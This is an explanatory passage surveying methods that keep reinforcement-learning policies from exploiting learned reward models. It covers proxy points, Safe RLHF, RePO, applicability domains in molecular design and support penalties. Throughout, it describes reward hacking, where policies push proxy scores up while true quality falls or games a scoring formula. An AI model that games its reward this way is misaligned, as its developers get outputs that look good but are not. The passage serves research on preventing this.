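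Capping the multipliers stops the growth, but the developer then has to notice that the multipliers have reached the cap. Another option is to let the policy miss a threshold and penalise the shortfall. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), on fine-tuning language models with a separate limit for each training example, allows an example to exceed its limit by an amount u, with a penalty proportional to u². If the penalty is cu², the multiplier for an unreachable limit stops rising at 2cu, where a slightly larger u would add as much penalty as it removes. With c = 10, the multipliers in the example would settle at about 1.4 for caution and 0.6 for completeness. Caution would then fall short by 0.07 and completeness by 0.03, which also shows the developer how far the thresholds exceed what is possible.

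### Holding each score at its proxy point

Thresholds can also prevent overoptimisation. If a score stops tracking true quality beyond a certain value, training can aim for that value instead of the maximum. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues called this value the *proxy point* in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), and tested the idea on GPT-2, a very small model by today's standards. The model had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score measured how closely the wording of the model's line matched the real one, and the other measured whether both lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The gold score was an average of other measures of wording and variety.

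Policies were first trained on each of the two learned scores alone, with no KL penalty. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, and the learned score's value at that peak was its proxy point. A surface was then fitted to the gold score as a function of both learned scores, and it peaked at a different pair of values from the two proxy points.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose true quality is 2x + 2y − x² − y² − xy, where x and y measure how far training has raised the two scores. If only x rises, quality peaks at x = 1, and likewise for y. If both rise, quality peaks at 1.33, when x = y = 2/3. Holding both x and y at 1 gives a quality of only 1, because the last term penalises raising them together. Two scores that both reward longer answers might behave like this.

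Moskovitz and colleagues compared several ways of using the proxy points. The best method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding both scores at their targets. Its multipliers could become negative, so it pushed down any score that rose too high. A version that only required each score to reach its target did slightly worse, perhaps because the intent score kept rising past its proxy point. Both methods beat maximising a weighted sum of the scores, even though the weighted sum used the best settings from ten trial runs, as many as it took to find the proxy points. The constrained method was also more stable when training lasted three times as long.

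The results depended on accurate targets. Setting the thresholds 10% too low made the gold score rise faster at first but level off lower. When they were 10% too high, the KL term had too little influence on the policy, which pushed the scores past their useful range and ended up worse. Targets from the joint surface worked better than those from each score alone.

Finding the targets requires some access to the gold measure, and fitting a surface becomes much harder with more scores. A grid with ten values per score has 100 points for two scores and 10 billion for ten. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run, which saved a lot of computation. They cautioned that the range of workable thresholds was small in their experiment, so the search may have started near a good pair. They also noted that the method still needs testing with more than two scores.

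A later comparison was less favourable to the threshold method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against one reward model and included the threshold method as a baseline. The method held the proxy score near its target, but the gold score kept changing. A threshold limits how much error can accumulate, but it doesn't determine how much of the score reflects quality, because error can replace quality while the score stays the same.

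### Safe RLHF

A threshold on a reward model's score also needs a meaningful scale, because a model trained only on comparisons has no fixed zero. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) solved this for harmfulness with a *cost model*. Annotators compared answers for harmfulness and also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The safety labels fix the zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe, because σ(c) becomes the estimated probability that an answer with cost c is unsafe.

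"Safe RLHF" set out to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost, a learned score for harmfulness, at or below zero for every answer. Standard reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so the method constrained the average cost instead and adjusted a multiplier on that constraint during training. Starting from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, it ran three rounds of collecting answers, training new scorers and updating the policy. The second and third rounds also included a search for prompts that made the model misbehave. Annotators found that the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and that helpfulness improved.

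In the first round, they compared the method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. These results support adjusting the weight during training, although an untested fixed weight, such as 1.5 or 3, might have come closer.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle both images and text. It adds αλJ to the logarithm of the multiplier λ at each update, where J is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit and α is a step size. This keeps λ positive but makes it grow very quickly if the violation persists. If αJ stays at 0.1, a multiplier of 1 reaches about 10 after ten updates and more than 300 after two more. Dividing the training signal by 1 + λ keeps the model's updates from growing with λ, but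 at λ = 9, helpfulness gets only a tenth of the total weight.

### Constraints on every prompt

An average constraint lets very safe answers make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this *safety compensation*. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the policy meets the constraint although half its answers are unsafe. In one of their experiments, the starting model already had an acceptable average cost, but nearly half its answers were unsafe, and training with the average constraint didn't make it any safer.

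Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so an answer earns no credit for being safer than necessary. The average of these values is zero only if every answer is safe. The usual theory of multipliers requires some policy to get strictly below the constraint's limit, but none can here, because the limit is zero and the average can't be negative. RePO therefore uses a penalty that can only rise, up to a cap. It trains the policy on helpfulness alone when an answer is safe, and on a mixture of helpfulness and cost when it is unsafe.

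| Starting model | Method | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No further training | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No further training | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

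RePO did better on every measure in the table. The GPT-4 column is the more informative test of safety, because RePO trained against the cost model that produced the other safety figures. GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. The two evaluations used partly different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure the cost model's errors, but it shows that a claim that every answer is safe holds only for the scorer used.

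Other recent methods change different parts of Safe RLHF:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and adds one. The statistics behind such guarantees are simple. If 400 new answers have an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 5, the upper 95% confidence limit is about +0.11, so the model might still violate the constraint. With 1,600 answers and the same average, the limit is −0.09.
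- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. In general, a fixed penalty on the shortfall from a threshold works if it is larger than the multiplier at the solution. In the medical example, any penalty above 2 would be enough. The developer doesn't know that number in advance, and too large a penalty makes training sensitive to noise.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged. It estimates the multiplier on a small calibration set and applies it while the model generates answers. The paper also describes a method called RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

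### What data can guarantee

Even with perfect scorers, a developer can only estimate a policy's averages from a sample. Chamon and Ribeiro, in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), define what it means to learn under constraints from limited data. For any small ε and δ, a learning method must, given enough examples, find a model that with probability at least 1 − δ

- comes within ε of the best performance that the constraints allow
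- misses each constraint by no more than about ε.

Ordinary learning theory guarantees only performance, and a model that performs well may violate the constraints. Chamon and Ribeiro show that, under their conditions, learning with constraints is essentially no harder than learning without them. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) extends the theory to a wider class of problems, but with a fixed tolerance that more data may not remove.

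A simple calculation shows why extra constraints need not require much more data. Suppose a developer wants to check one finished policy on scores from 0 to 1, with every average accurate to within 0.05 and a 5% chance of any failure. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, and the union bound, the number of answers required is

ln(2m/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²),

where m is the number of constraints. This is 738 for one constraint and 1,476 for forty. Training needs more data than checking, because the algorithm chooses among many policies and may pick one that looks good by luck.

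The guarantee has two limits for learned scorers. It applies only to the scores, so if the correctness scorer overrates confident prose, a policy can meet the correctness threshold with confident mistakes, and more prompts won't fix this. It also assumes that the examples come from fixed distributions, but a policy's outputs change during reinforcement learning. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) extends the guarantee from averages to constraints on individual points, but this doesn't make the scores more accurate.

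### Keeping the search inside every scorer's domain

Another approach is to search only where the scorers are reliable. This is common in drug design, where generative models propose molecules and other models predict their properties. These predictions are often inaccurate for new kinds of molecule. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) warns that a generator can then satisfy a combined score without meeting the project's aims.

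Chemists call the region where they trust a predictor its *applicability domain*. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) count a molecule as inside the domain if its *Tanimoto similarity* to at least one molecule in the predictor's training data reaches a chosen reliability level ρ. To calculate this similarity, they represent each molecule as a set of structural features, then divide the number of features the two molecules share by the number that occur in at least one of them. Raising ρ makes the domain smaller and the predictions inside it more trustworthy.

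The study used three predictors to design possible cancer drugs. The predictors estimated how strongly a molecule blocks EGFR (a protein that several cancer drugs target), how well it resists being broken down by the body, and how easily it passes through cell membranes. A molecule's reward was the weighted geometric mean of the scaled predictions if it was inside all three domains, and zero otherwise.

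Levels set too high might leave the three domains with no overlap, or with an overlap where the generator found nothing, while levels set too low would make the predictions unreliable. With 80 possible levels per predictor, there were 512,000 combinations, and testing each one required a full design run. The researchers' method, DyRAMO, tried 40. It chose the first ten at random and the other 30 with an algorithm that used earlier results to search for combinations with both high reliability and good predicted properties. The final levels were 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability. The EGFR level was highest partly because the researchers had given it priority.

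When Yoshizawa and colleagues ignored reliability, the generator also found molecules with excellent predictions, but these looked nothing like known EGFR drugs and were far from the training data. With DyRAMO, many designs contained a structure typical of such drugs. After the team removed approved EGFR drugs from the training data, DyRAMO still proposed one of them, gefitinib. This is good evidence that the method can find real drugs, although rediscovering a drug whose close relatives remain in the data is easier than finding a new type. Similarity to the training data doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction, since a small change to a molecule sometimes alters its activity drastically.

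### Trust as a joint-satisfiability problem

If Dᵢ is the domain of scorer i, a search that trusts every scorer has to stay within

D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ D_k.

Like a feasible set, this region cannot grow when the developer adds a scorer. Suppose each domain covers 30% of the candidates, independently of the others. Three domains overlap on 2.7% of candidates, but thirteen overlap on about one in six million. To keep an overlap of 2.7% with thirteen scorers, each domain would have to cover 76% of the candidates, which would require much lower reliability levels. Real domains usually overlap more than independent ones would, especially if the scorers learned from similar data.

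Yoshizawa and colleagues also tried thirteen properties, allowing only three reliability levels for each (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5), which still gave about 1.6 million combinations. Most of the levels they found were low, which they attribute to the difficulty of the problem. In another test, they removed 777 molecules that closely resembled molecules in another predictor's training data. DyRAMO still rediscovered known EGFR inhibitors among them, so domains can overlap even when the datasets have few similar molecules.

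The regions where each scorer is reliable may not overlap, even if an excellent output exists. Suppose the medical assistant's caution scorer was trained only on one-line refusals, and its brevity scorer only on answers of at least twenty words. No answer resembles the training data of both. The developer could lower the standard for reliability or collect new judgements, for example on cautious answers of thirty words. Pooling the two regions wouldn't help, because an answer near one scorer's data could still be far from the other's.

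Even without a reliability requirement, a generator succeeds less often when it must satisfy more predictors at once. *Molecular Design in Synthetically Accessible Chemical Space via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Horwood and Noutahi, 2020) compared two methods as the number of objectives rose from two to four. Success collapsed for the method that built molecules atom by atom, and declined gradually for the one that combined existing building blocks through known chemical reactions. On a separate task, scored by a simple formula for how well a molecule dissolves in fat, the atom-by-atom method added large numbers of halogen and phosphorus atoms, which the formula rewards. Limiting the generator to plausible steps can therefore rule out some exploits without any estimate of the scorer's reliability.

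### Penalising doubtful outputs

A fixed boundary treats an output just outside a domain as worthless. Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, tested two more gradual methods. The first adds reliability as another component of the combined score. The second leaves the score unchanged but gives molecules with uncertain scores less weight in the policy update.

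The most realistic test of accuracy used a predictor of EGFR activity trained on 800 molecules, and a second model trained on about 36,000 to check its results. When uncertainty was ignored, the predicted activity rose steadily during training, but the second model's estimate didn't. The second model confirmed about half of the apparent successes, or hits. Giving uncertain molecules less weight raised this share to about 75% and nearly doubled the number of confirmed hits. Adding reliability to the score reduced uncertainty but produced about as many hits and false hits as ignoring uncertainty did.

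Medina and Janet suggest that adding reliability to the score changes the goal. In a geometric mean with equal weights, a molecule with an activity score of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.4 scores 0.60 and ranks below one with 0.65 for both. Weighting the updates by reliability keeps the original goal and lets the policy learn more from reliable scores. But a molecule with a high, unreliable score still produces a smaller positive update, so the policy might eventually favour it if training runs long enough.

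They also ran artificial tests in which random noise grew with distance from the training data. With two noisy scorers, the policy moved towards the region where both were reliable even without the new methods, which made little difference. The methods helped more when most of the initial molecules were far from the training data. With the real predictor, the policy's own tendency to move towards the reliable region was much weaker, probably because a learned model overrates the same molecule every time. Training can exploit a consistent error, whereas random noise mostly averages out.

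For language models, Dai, Chen and colleagues estimate reliability from the text in the reward model's training data. They train the reward model to predict the next token in that text as well as to score answers. An answer is *supported* if these predictions treat each of its tokens as a possible continuation. In their experiments, the reward model's ranking matched the gold model's in 75.91% of comparisons involving supported answers, but in only 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew during ordinary training.

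Their method, BSPO, assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. They prove that an idealised version converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. In experiments with three sizes of reward model, the gold score kept rising under BSPO, while most of the alternatives, including a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, overoptimised.

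A support penalty allows some changes that a KL penalty discourages. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of good answer once in a thousand attempts, but the reward model saw many such answers in training. A policy that always writes this kind of answer has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the starting policy, but a support penalty doesn't discourage it. But a support penalty can't correct the reward model's errors on familiar text. If annotators preferred long answers, long answers are supported and the reward model still overrates them. A support penalty can also miss a strange answer made up of individually plausible tokens.

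Dai, Chen and colleagues leave the use of several reward models to future work. Requiring every scorer to support every token could quickly become restrictive as scorers are added. Suppose each scorer supports 99.9% of the tokens in the answers that a policy would otherwise write, independently across tokens and scorers. One scorer would support every token in a 300-token answer 74% of the time, four scorers would all do so 30% of the time, and ten would all do so only 5% of the time.

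### What caution costs

All these methods can reject outputs that are better than anything in the trusted region. A new type of drug differs from known drugs almost by definition, so a strict similarity requirement gives it a reward of zero. Too much caution can also make the search less productive within the trusted region. When Medina and Janet combined their two methods in the artificial tests, the policy reached reliable regions sooner but found considerably fewer hits. It seemed to settle too early and propose variations on the same structures.

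Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how the outputs will be used. Suppose 1,000 candidates lie outside the trusted region, and 20 of them are outstanding. The scorer rates all 20 highly, but also 80 poor ones. If the candidates are a medical assistant's answers, sending these 100 to users would mean sending 80 poor answers, so the assistant should stay in the trusted region. If they are molecules, a laboratory that could test 50 of the 100 would expect to find ten outstanding ones, and might accept the 40 failures.

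Testing also produces new training data near the candidates that couldn't be scored reliably. Yoshizawa and colleagues expect such data to enlarge the applicability domains, though at considerable expense. With several scorers, the most useful new examples are probably those just outside one scorer's domain but inside all the others, because one new set of judgements could bring them into the region where every scorer is reliable.
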